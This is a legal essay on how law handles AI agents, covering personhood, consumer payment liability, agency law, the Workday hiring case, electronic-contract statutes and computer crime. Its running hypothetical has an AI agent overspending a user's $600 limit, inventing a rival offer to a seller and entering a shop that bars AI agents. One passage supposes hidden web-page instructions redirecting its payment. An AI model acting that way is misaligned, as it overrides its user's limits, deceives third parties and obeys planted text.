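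Most AI agents do have a user and a deployer, so a legislature could treat one much as the Privy Council treated the idol, with a named human to represent it and a fund to pay its debts. It would need a reason to do so when a claimant can already sue the deployer. (AI agents with no identifiable owner raise a separate problem of liability.)

### Thaler's inventor and Thaler's author

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has spent years asking patent and copyright offices to recognise his AI systems as inventors and authors, but not as owners. His patent applications named a system called DABUS as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light, and claimed the patents for Thaler because he owned DABUS. The cases therefore depended on whether an inventor or author must be capable of holding the rights that arise from its work.

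The wording of US patent law left little room to argue that an AI could be an inventor. The Patent Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, relied on *Mohamad* for the ordinary meaning of "individual" and noted that the Act also refers to an inventor as "himself or herself". Congress added the definition in 2011, so it does not predate computers.

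The UK's Patents Act 1977 uses less obviously human language and defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. Thaler argued that he owned what DABUS devised, just as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The UK Supreme Court rejected this in December 2023. It held that an applicant has to identify the "person" he believes to be the inventor, and that DABUS was not a person of any kind. It also held that the rule about calves applies to tangible property, and an invention is intangible. The court added that the case would have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor himself and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

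In July 2021, Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia accepted Thaler's argument and held that an AI system could be an "inventor". Australia's Patents Act 1990 does not define the word. Beach reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "dishwasher", and that an agent noun can name either a person or a thing that does the work. The Act allows only a "person" to receive a patent, but that person can derive title from the inventor. Thaler owned and controlled DABUS, so in Beach's view he could derive title from it.

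Five judges of the same court unanimously reversed this decision in April 2022. They reasoned that everyone else on the Act's list of people who may receive a patent gets title from the inventor, so the inventor must be a person with a title to pass on. The High Court of Australia refused to hear an appeal.

Nothing in the word "inventor" itself requires a human, as Beach argued, but the appeal judges had the better argument about the Act, under which somebody's property right arises from what the inventor does. Their reasoning does not extend to every agent noun. For example, a rule that required a "sender" to label commercial email would not depend on whether the sender could own or transfer anything.

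In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice agreed that only a human can be an inventor, but allowed Thaler to name himself as the inventor with a note that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention.

Thaler's 2019 copyright application for the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* stated that a machine had created the work autonomously. Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain* recounts that he listed his "Creativity Machine" as the sole author and himself only as the owner. The Copyright Office refused to register the work because it had no human author. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* notes that the Copyright Act does not define "author", so the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had to work from the rest of the statute when it upheld the refusal in 2025. Several of the statute's provisions make no sense for a machine. Copyright belongs at first to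 the author, who must therefore be able to own property. It normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and can pass to the author's surviving family.

Thaler pointed out that the Act already accepts authors that are not human, since an employer, including a company, counts as the author of what its employees create at work. The court answered that such an employer is "considered" the author under the Act, which is different from being the author. The answer is sound, but it also shows how easily a legislature can designate an author for a work that lacks one. Britain did this in 1988 for computer-generated works with no human author by treating the person who made the necessary arrangements for the work as its author, so the machine needs no legal status.

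On 2 March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, calls this the end of the road "at least for now". The refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place but does not endorse its reasoning.

The courts accepted Thaler's statement that no human had contributed to the picture, a statement few other applicants would want to make. A user who gives an AI agent detailed instructions and edits the result may still be an author of his own contribution. But text that an AI agent writes on its own, such as the laptop agent's message to the seller, probably has no author under American copyright law, even though the message is a communication with a sender and a recipient.

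### States that rule out AI personhood

Several American states have denied AI legal personhood by statute rather than leave the question to judges. Idaho ruled out personhood in 2022 for artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. North Dakota added a similar exclusion to its general definition of "person" in 2023. Utah's H.B. 249, passed in 2024, forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, plants, bodies of water or the weather. Much of this wording is aimed at campaigns for the rights of animals and rivers, which had led to lawsuits.

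These laws prevent an AI agent from owning property or being a defendant under state law, though no court was going to allow that anyway. They do not identify who is responsible for what the agent does, and a defendant could even try to use them to avoid liability. If a state statute applies only when "a person" makes a false statement, a company could argue that its software made the statement and that the legislature has declared software not to be a person. Utah ruled out this argument for its consumer-protection laws in the same year with another statute, S.B. 149, which bars a business from defending itself by arguing that generative AI made the offending statement or committed the offending act.

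### Who bears the $2,000

The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 uses "person" to define an "unauthorized" transfer from a consumer's bank account, and it limits what the consumer can lose through one. According to the U.S. Code's *Congressional findings and declaration of purpose*, Congress passed the Act because it was unclear how existing consumer law applied to electronic transfers. A transfer is unauthorized if "a person other than the consumer" initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by someone the consumer gave a card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorized.

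Suppose the laptop user had entered his debit card details into the AI agent and the $2,000 laptop never arrives, so he receives no benefit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers the detailed rules under the Act, known as Regulation E. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits "person" to natural persons and organisations. The software is therefore not a person, and a court has to decide who initiated the payment.

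If the AI agent was the user's tool, the user initiated the payment himself. No other person was involved, so the payment was not unauthorized and he bears the full $2,000.

A court could instead decide that the deployer initiated the payment by running the AI agent on its servers. The deployer, an organisation, had no authority to spend more than $600. But the user had furnished it with his card details, so the exclusion applies. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer is "fully liable" for transfers made by someone, such as a family member or co-worker, who receives access and exceeds the authority given. The user would therefore bear all $2,000, not just the $600 he had approved.

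Treating the AI agent as a person would not help the consumer either, since he furnished his details to it. He might reply that the exclusion covers only access furnished to a "person", and that software is not one. But then the software would not be a "person other than the consumer" under the main definition either. To win, he would need the court to find that the deployer initiated the payment, although he had given the means of access only to its software. It is hard to argue that only the software received the card details when the deployer's servers store them.

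The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) considers it largely settled that anyone who gives his credentials to another person or an AI bears the consequences until he notifies the bank. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), however, treats as open whether authorising an AI agent amounts to giving it an access device. Goodwin's view fits the text better, because most ways of avoiding the exclusion also take the payment outside the definition.

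The $50 and $500 caps apply only if the transfer was unauthorized, as it would be if a thief had stolen the user's card details and used an AI agent to buy the laptop for himself. Under the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the $50 cap applies to a consumer who notifies the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. The $500 cap applies to a consumer who waits longer, but the extra liability covers only payments made after those two days that earlier notice would have prevented. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives the example of a consumer who reports a stolen card late but bears only $50 of a $600 payment made the day after the theft.

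| How the $2,000 payment came about (no laptop arrives) | Unauthorized? | User bears |
|---|---|---|
| The user initiated it, with the AI agent as his tool | No | $2,000 |
| The deployer initiated it with card details the user had furnished | No | $2,000 |
| The AI agent counts as a person and used details the user had furnished | No | $2,000 |
| The deployer initiated it after the user had told the bank to stop accepting its payments | Yes | $0 if he reports it in time |
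| A thief used stolen card details, and the user told the bank within two business days of learning of the theft | Yes | $50 |
| A thief used them after those two days, and the user had still not told the bank | Yes | $500 if earlier notice would have prevented the payment |

If no card or code was lost or stolen, a consumer who reports an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank statement showing it bears none of the loss. If he misses that deadline, he loses this protection only for transfers made after the 60 days, so he would still bear none of the loss from a single payment that had already appeared on the statement.

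The user might also recover his money if an outsider had hidden instructions in a web page that made the AI agent pay the outsider. The outsider is a person, and the user never furnished him with anything. The bank could answer that the payment still came from software the user had given access to. If the user won, he would be better protected against a criminal than against a mistake by his own AI agent.

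If the laptop does arrive, the bank can add that the user received a benefit, even though he never wanted to spend so much.

The user can also follow Regulation E's separate procedure for errors. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) explains that "errors" include "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorized ones. If the user complains in time, the bank generally has 10 business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 calendar days, or 90 for some payments such as point-of-sale debit card purchases, if it provisionally returns the money. It may hold back up to $50 if it has reason to think the transfer was unauthorized. The bank has to prove that the transfer was authorized.

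In the laptop case, the bank could do so by showing that the user had given the AI agent his card details. The payment also doesn't look "incorrect", since the bank was instructed to pay $2,000 and did. The mistake happened before the instruction reached the bank. So the user might get his money back for several weeks and then lose it again.

If the purchase had been made with a credit card, it would have fallen under the Truth in Lending Act, which caps liability for unauthorized use at $50. That cap does not apply when the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, so the parties would have much the same dispute. Card networks voluntarily promise more protection than the law requires, and technical rules may settle some cases without recourse to the statutes. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes a Google payment protocol that uses cryptographic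 signatures to tie a transaction to limits the consumer has stated. If the $600 limit had been in such a signed record, a payment system could have refused the $2,000 payment.

### Duties without personhood

The payment rules cannot bind an AI agent because they regulate only consumers, banks and other persons. A legislature could change this by giving AI agents legal duties without making them persons, as *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes. The article calls an entity a "legal actor" if the law treats its actions as its own and imposes duties on it, whether or not it has rights. Children and people in a coma have rights but few or no duties, and the article argues that it is equally coherent for an entity to have duties but few or no rights. An AI agent could be a legal actor because it can read a law, reason about what the law requires and act accordingly.

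The proposal addresses the risk of "AI henchmen", the article's term for AI agents that serve their users loyally and obey the law only when breaking it would leave the user worse off. A human employee whose manager orders a fraud may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. An AI agent has neither motive unless its developer designs it to refuse, and some customers would pay for one that does not refuse. The proposal would therefore require developers to build AI agents that refuse unlawful instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic already tell their models to avoid illegal activity, but as company policy.

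The duties would come mainly from basic criminal, constitutional and tort law, not from every regulation. The article's case for these duties is strongest for AI agents that exercise government power, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. There, a deployer might have to show that an agent follows the law before being allowed to use it. The article leaves open whether ordinary commercial uses should face similar requirements.

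Some critics object that an AI agent is a tool, and that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing. The article replies that it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if the knife could do so and could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it. This answers the objection that such a duty is impossible, but a legislature could get the same result by requiring manufacturers to sell only knives that retract.

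The same difficulty affects enforcement. An AI agent has no money to pay a fine and no liberty to lose. Companies can't be imprisoned either, but the article acknowledges that the law controls them by regulating the humans who act for them. For AI agents, the article relies on sanctions and design requirements for developers, deployers and users. In practice, a court would therefore enforce the duty of a human or a company, and would use the AI agent's own duty as the standard for judging whether the agent was designed well enough.

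Giving the AI agent its own duty could still affect vicarious liability, which makes one person liable for another's wrong, typically an employer for an employee's. This doctrine normally requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and something without duties cannot commit one. Giving the agent a duty also helps answer the worry that blaming AI agents would let companies escape liability. The article argues that a company which creates and directs a new kind of actor should be responsible for making it follow the law. It would matter a great deal whether a legislature wrote that responsibility into the statute, because a duty placed on the AI agent alone would leave an injured person with nobody to collect from.

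Alexander and colleagues would object to the halfway status itself. They expect hybrids of person and object to make the law incoherent, and cite slavery, under which American law treated enslaved people as persons in some respects and property in others. The comparison is imperfect, because enslaved people were human beings whom the law wronged by denying them rights, and nobody has shown that current AI agents have a similar claim. Alexander and colleagues would keep today's systems as objects and consider full personhood only for a few much more human-like ones in the future. But their concern about coherence also matters in practice, because if the law treats a payment as the AI agent's own action, a bank, a seller and a court all need to know whether it is still the user's action as well.

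Many duties also depend on what someone knew or intended, and the article discusses several ways to apply them to software. It also suggests that a legislature could write separate offences, with no mental element, for AI agents. Under a rule against false statements made to obtain property, the laptop agent would have broken the law when it invented the rival offer. The rule would not cover the $2,000 payment, which broke the user's instructions but no law.

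## "Agent" and "electronic agent"

A user who wants his $2,000 back from the laptop seller has to argue that he never agreed to the price. Human agents commit other people to contracts every day, and engineers call the software an agent too, although it is not a legal person. Statutes use the word in two more senses, so whether the software is an agent depends on which sense is meant.

| Where "agent" appears | What makes something an agent | Can software be one? |
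|---|---|---|
| Computer science | It perceives its surroundings and acts towards a goal | Yes |
| Common law of agency | It agrees to act for someone else, under that person's control | No |
| Discrimination statutes that define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer | On one court's reading, the employer has handed it a function such as hiring | No court has held so, but the company that supplies the software may be one |
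| Electronic-commerce statutes ("electronic agent") | It acts without a human reviewing the action at the time | Yes, by definition |

### Authority, and why a program has none

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, shows that he wants another, the agent, to act on his behalf and subject to his control, and the agent agrees. The agent must put the principal's interests first. The agent can also change the principal's legal position. For example, when a buying agent signs a contract for a principal, the principal owes the price. How far this power extends depends on the agent's authority.

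Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. It includes steps the principal never mentioned. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss tells him at three in the afternoon to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. He probably had authority to choose it, because the boss stressed the urgency and set no price limit. He would not have had that authority if the boss had said to spend at most $100.

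Apparent authority depends on the other party's reasonable belief that the agent has authority, and that belief must come from something the principal did. Suppose a company makes someone its purchasing manager and privately tells her to spend no more than $600 on any one item. A supplier who knows only her title can hold the company to a $2,000 order. The supplier could not do so if the only evidence of her authority was her own word.

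If an agent has neither kind of authority, the principal owes nothing unless he later ratifies the deal, for example by keeping the goods once he knows the facts. The supplier can still hold the agent liable, because an agent who claims authority implicitly promises that the claim is true.

Under the Restatement, a computer program cannot be an agent, even though the laptop purchase looks like a textbook case of an agent exceeding actual authority. An agent must be a person, and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other instrument. Desai and Riedl explain that a tool increases what its user can do, while a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality.

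The Restatement dates from 2006 and limits its point about programs to "at present". An AI agent can now interpret a vague instruction much as the assistant did, and it can type "I agree". It still cannot owe a duty of loyalty or pay damages for breaking one. Classifying it as a tool, however, may leave its user with more liability than someone who sends a human with the same instructions, because the question of exceeding authority does not arise for a tool.

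### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known American employment case about AI and the word "agent" doesn't depend on whether software can be an agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and was rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

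Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by an "employer", which it defines to include "any agent" of an employer. The federal statutes on age and disability discrimination have similar definitions. Workday argued that it was a software vendor and that none of these statutes covered it.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let most of the case proceed in July 2024. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) treats a third party as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally exercise, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had alleged that Workday's tools did more than apply the employers' own criteria by rote. Lin contrasted those tools with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by birthdate before rejecting everyone over forty.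 The spreadsheet's vendor is not an agent, because its program does not help decide whom to hire.

The alleged agent is Workday, the company, which allegedly used its software to do the job delegated to it. Lin concluded that Workday qualified as an agent because of what its tools did. She also wrote that the statutes do not distinguish between delegating functions to "an automated agent" and to a human one, which might suggest that the software itself was the agent, but the defendant was a corporation. She compared the case to one from 1982 in which a pension administrator was liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher benefits. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

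Workday also argued at the hearing that "any agent" only makes employers liable for their agents' acts, not the agents themselves. It relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit refused to hold individual supervisors liable under Title VII. Lin found that Workday had raised the argument too late, and that it was wrong anyway. *Miller* was based on individual employees' limited means and employers' close control over them, and neither reason applied to Workday.

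She then described a vendor that sells employers a tool knowing, but not telling them, that it screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know this to be liable for intentional discrimination, so it appeared that nobody would be liable if the vendor was not an agent.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. She also dismissed the theory that Workday was an "employment agency", since it did not find candidates for employers. She let the case proceed on claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group whether or not anyone intended it.

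In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over forty to join the age claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she thought evidence common to all of them could show whether the system had a disparate impact, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the recommendations. In July she extended the group to include people screened by features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024.

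The orders of 2026 have mostly gone against Workday:

- On 6 March, Lin held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute. Workday had argued that an earlier decision to that effect depended on deference to a federal regulator, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which *Loper Bright* had ended. HR Dive (2026) reports her answer that the decision had not depended on deference, and that courts may still give weight to a regulator's view if they find it persuasive.
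- On 22 June, she let claims under California law proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that she treated Workday as directly liable for its own conduct on employers' behalf, so its liability doesn't turn on that of its customers. She struck out a new theory based on how Workday screens its own staff, which the plaintiffs had no permission to add.
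- In July, she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling at once. She reasoned that an appeal would not bring the case closer to its end, as Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

No court has yet found that Workday was anyone's agent, because the rulings on its motions to dismiss took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to refuse a class action and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" in the filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. It argues that a court could judge agency only job by job, because recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers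 that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

The comparison between employers is mainly about causation, but Lin's own test gives some support to the job-by-job argument. If two employers buy the same software, one that rejects everyone below a certain score has handed over the decision, but one whose recruiters read every application has not.

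### The text of Title VII after *Loper Bright*

The EEOC supported Mobley's agency theory in a brief in April 2024. Nine months later, under a new administration, it withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. In *Algorithm as Agent* (*Stanford Law Review Online*, September 2026), Chang argues that the theory can survive without the EEOC because it never relied on the regulator.

The argument starts with Title VII, which does not define "agent". In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that when Congress uses a term with a settled common-law meaning, courts should presume that Congress meant to adopt that meaning. Under *Loper Bright*, courts must find a statute's best meaning with the ordinary tools of interpretation, which include this presumption. The presumption leads to the Restatement's definition, under which a vendor is an employer's agent only if the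 employer assents to the vendor acting for it, the vendor agrees, and the vendor acts on the employer's behalf and is subject to its control.

Control is the difficult element because an employer can't inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise each rejection. Chang argues that the right to control is enough, even if the employer never uses it, and that employers keep this right because they can reconfigure the software, override its results, switch features off or end the contract. But a company that uses a spreadsheet can do all of this too, so this kind of control does not distinguish Workday from the vendors that Lin excluded.

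Whether a vendor counts as an agent depends mainly on what Chang calls "decisional weight". A vendor that supplies a database without scoring anyone has none. A vendor whose recommendations recruiters could reject, but almost never do, has as much as one whose software rejects applicants automatically. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is outside the definition because it has not agreed to act for the employers who run it. This boundary is sensible, but it comes more from Lin's delegation test than from the common-law definition.

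A judge who followed *New Prime* would also want to know what "agent" meant in 1964, but the Restatement that Chang relies on appeared in 2006. This weakens the argument only slightly, because the previous edition, from 1958, also required consent, action on another's behalf and control. But both definitions concern persons, so the argument works only for the company. It does not support Chang's closing remark that the algorithm was always the agent.

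As Chang acknowledges, Workday used *Loper Bright* against the age claim, not the agency theory, and Lin rejected the argument. Workday's reply on the agency theory is *Miller*, which is a better reply than Chang allows. A supervisor who hires and fires for a company is a clear example of a common-law agent, yet the Ninth Circuit held that "any agent" did not make supervisors liable. The court must therefore have read the phrase more narrowly than its common-law meaning, and it did so because of the statute's purpose. The plaintiffs need the text to show that the statute covers Workday and the purpose to explain why supervisors are not liable. Lin's order can be defended on those terms, but a strict textualist on appeal might be uncomfortable with the combination.

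Regulations from October 2025 largely remove the doubt for claims under California's own employment law. They define an agent as "any person acting on behalf of an employer" to exercise a traditional employer function, including through an automated decision system. Here too, the agent is the person using the system, not the system itself.

### Electronic agents

Legislatures addressed contracts made by software long before AI agents appeared. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999 is a model law that every American state except New York has adopted. The federal E-SIGN Act followed in 2000. Under both, an "electronic agent" is software or another automated tool that takes a step by itself, or answers an electronic record, "without review or action by an individual". E-SIGN adds that this refers to review at the time of the action, so a program still qualifies if a user reviews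 what it did afterward.

The laptop agent easily fits the definition, and UETA's drafters expected something like it. In their official comment, they assumed that programs follow preset instructions, but predicted that AI might produce electronic agents able to act autonomously, "and not just automatically", and invited courts to interpret the definition accordingly. Few other statutory terms that now apply to AI agents have commentary inviting courts to do this.

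Despite its name, an electronic agent has no authority to exceed and no duty of loyalty to breach. The drafters describe it as a tool. Under the two Acts, automation alone doesn't invalidate a contract. UETA allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. The user therefore cannot escape the contract just by showing that he was unaware of it.

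E-SIGN and UETA give much less guidance on whose contract it is. E-SIGN protects the contract only if the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that this leaves courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate. UETA attributes an electronic record to a person "if it was the act of the person", which is close to circular. The official comment helps a little by treating the actions of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. But an AI agent may run on a deployer's servers, use a developer's model and carry out a user's task, and the comment doesn't explain how to tell whose electronic agent it is. If it makes a purchase in the user's name, through the user's account and with the user's card, the natural answer is that it is the user's electronic agent.

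UETA also lets an individual undo a transaction if he made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the program gave him no chance to correct it. He must promptly report the error and return what he received, without having benefited from it. This would help a shopper who typed 100 instead of 10 at an automated checkout. It probably doesn't help the laptop user, because his own software made the error.

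### When the computer gets it wrong

American courts dealt with computer errors before statutes did. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a driver's car insurance had lapsed before he had an accident. He then paid the overdue premium, and the insurer's computer reinstated the policy with effect from before the accident, although the company already knew about the accident. State Farm argued that it should not be held responsible for the computer's error. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and held the company responsible.

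The court reasoned that a computer acts only on the information and directions that humans supply, so the reinstatement resulted from oversights by State Farm's staff. This reasoning fits an AI agent badly, because the laptop user told the agent to spend at most $600 and no programmer told the software to ignore that limit. But the simpler idea that a company cannot disown decisions it lets a machine send out still applies.

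*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's Court of Appeal, concerns trades that two programs made at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by algorithm. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut its own quoting program off from outside price data, which left little liquidity on the exchange. B2C2's program then used a price its programmer had set in advance, and offered to sell ether at 10 bitcoin each, when the usual rate was about 0.04. The exchange's software treated some traders who had borrowed money as short of collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether.

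Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of a term that made completed trades irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. But no human at B2C2 knew of the trades or the mistake when the programs traded.

Because the algorithm was deterministic, meaning that the same input always led to the same output, the majority looked to the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such an offer, and had meant to exploit the mistake. He had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin as protection in case market data ran out, not as a trap. The majority also thought that the buyers had been mistaken only about how the exchange would work, not about any term of the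 contract. B2C2 won on the contract by four to one.

Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that the trader would have thought something had gone badly wrong. His approach is easier to apply to an AI agent than a test based on the programmer's knowledge. Nobody at a developer sets a fallback price for laptops, so the programmer would almost never have the relevant knowledge, and nearly every bargain would stand, however strange. The judge at first instance had limited his reasoning to programs without a mind of their own and left more advanced programs for another case.

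Two disputes about chatbots had opposite outcomes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a man who booked flights after his grandmother's death that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation.

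In a ruling reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a man's claim against the provider of a general-purpose chatbot. The chatbot had given him wrong information about a university campus, insisted that the information was right, and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was not. He sued for 9,999 yuan. The court held that an AI cannot make a declaration of intention, which Chinese law requires for a binding promise. It also held that the chatbot was not the provider's agent, that the provider had not used the chatbot to convey an intention of its own, and that the user could not reasonably have relied on such a promise. A separate tort claim failed because the provider had taken reasonable care and the user had not proved any harm.

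Both decisions treat the chatbot as something other than a person, so that does not explain their different outcomes. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to tell customers about its own fares, and the customer lost money by believing it. The Chinese company offered a program that would talk about anything, and compensating users for wrong answers was not part of its business. The legal claims also differed. The Canadian tribunal compensated a loss caused by careless information, and did not have to decide whether the airline had promised anything. The Hangzhou court might well have held a shop to a refund offered by its own customer-service chatbot.

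### Does the user owe $2,000?

If the AI agent is a tool, the user has probably bought the laptop, because he set the software to work through his account and the $600 limit was only an instruction to his own software. *Bockhorst* and UETA's comments both support this conclusion. His best defense is the ordinary contract rule on one-sided mistakes, which in many American courts can release a party if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. The seller had no reason to know if similar laptops sell for $2,000, but she probably did if they sell for $600 and the buyer suddenly offered more than three times as much.

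Under agency law, the software had no actual authority to spend $2,000, so the seller would have to rely on apparent authority or a similar doctrine. The user had given the software his login and card, and a seller who saw an order from his account could reasonably believe that he had authorized it. He would therefore also owe the price under agency law, unless the software had mentioned the $600 limit while bargaining. If he keeps the laptop after learning what it cost, he ratifies the purchase and owes the price whether or not the software had authority.

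The two approaches give different results if the AI agent opens the account at the shop by itself and the seller knows that she is dealing with software. The user has then done nothing that the seller could see, and her belief in the agent's authority comes from the agent's own conduct. That is not enough for apparent authority, so the user would owe nothing under agency law. If the agent is treated as his tool, he would still owe $2,000. A human agent who claimed authority he lacked would have to compensate the seller, but software cannot.

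The majority's approach in *Quoine* is the harshest on the user. His mistake was about how his own software would behave, not about a term of the contract, and he would also have to show what the seller knew. If her shop also sold through a simple program, he would have to show what the person who wrote it knew. Mance's approach would release him if the price was absurd enough. Under the Hangzhou court's reasoning he would probably have to pay, because he used the software to convey an intention to buy, and a seller can rely on a completed payment in a way that nobody can rely on a chatbot's boast. *Moffatt* concerned compensation for false information, so it does not really address the price. It is more relevant to the invented rival offer, for which the seller would have to show that she lost money by believing it.

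### Should agency law extend to AI agents?

Agency law is attractive because it already has rules for an actor who has discretion, works from imperfect instructions and deals with a stranger. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that agency law's rules on authority would distribute the risk of errors more fairly than a rule that always binds the operator. For example, a shop dealing with unknown software, with no sign of who is behind it, is better placed than the user to ask for confirmation before accepting $2,000.

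In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation mainly to identify what can go wrong. The agent knows things the principal does not, has discretion the principal can't fully specify, and may not be loyal. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work. A principal can pay a human agent a commission, monitor the agent's work or sue, but software does not respond to a commission and can act too fast for anyone to monitor. Kolt therefore proposes new rules and technical systems that make AI agents more visible to outsiders, allocate liability for them and take account of people other than their users.

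Desai and Riedl agree that the doctrines do not transfer directly, but they find Kolt's proposals too general for engineers to use and object that his account of agency law neglects third parties in contract cases. They would use agency law to identify harms, then look for ways to prevent them in software. Online services already accept requests from other programs only through defined interfaces, which restrict what an AI agent can do. Developers could also train models to respect something like the duty of loyalty and have them explain a planned action so that the user can stop it. Desai and Riedl worry that treating software as a legal agent would encourage people to treat it as a person and let companies use it to avoid liability, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

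Their engineering solutions would often be better than a lawsuit, but when an interface had no spending limit or the explanation was wrong, a court still has to decide who bears the loss.

In contract disputes, courts should probably keep treating the AI agent as a tool, but borrow from apparent authority the question of what the other side could reasonably believe, given what the user did. A court can ask this without pretending that the software consented to anything, and "legally attributable" in E-SIGN is broad enough to allow it. The user would still owe $2,000 for an ordinary laptop bought through his own account. He would have a defence if the price was plainly a mistake, or if he had never given the seller any reason to think that he accepted responsibility for the order. The risk is that deployers would try to use the same defence. It would rarely work for a company like Air Canada,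 because a business that has an AI agent deal with its customers gives them good reason to believe that the agent speaks for the business.

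## "Access" and "authorization" in computer crime statutes

Before the laptop agent could agree to a price, it had to log in to a shop that forbids AI agents. It used the user's password, as he wanted. Whether anyone committed a crime depends on the meaning of "access" and "authorization" (permission for that access) in computer crime statutes. Legislatures chose both words with human intruders in mind, and it is unclear how either applies to a program that holds a valid password.

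### The elements of the federal offence

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its first version, from 1984, protected only computers that held national security or financial information or that the government used. Since 1996 it has covered any "protected computer", a term that includes every computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, and so in practice any computer connected to the internet.

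The Act's broadest offence is intentionally accessing such a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information. Victims can also sue. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) lists what they must prove: intentional access, a lack of authorization, information obtained as a result, a protected computer, and a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The Act defines neither "access" nor "authorization".

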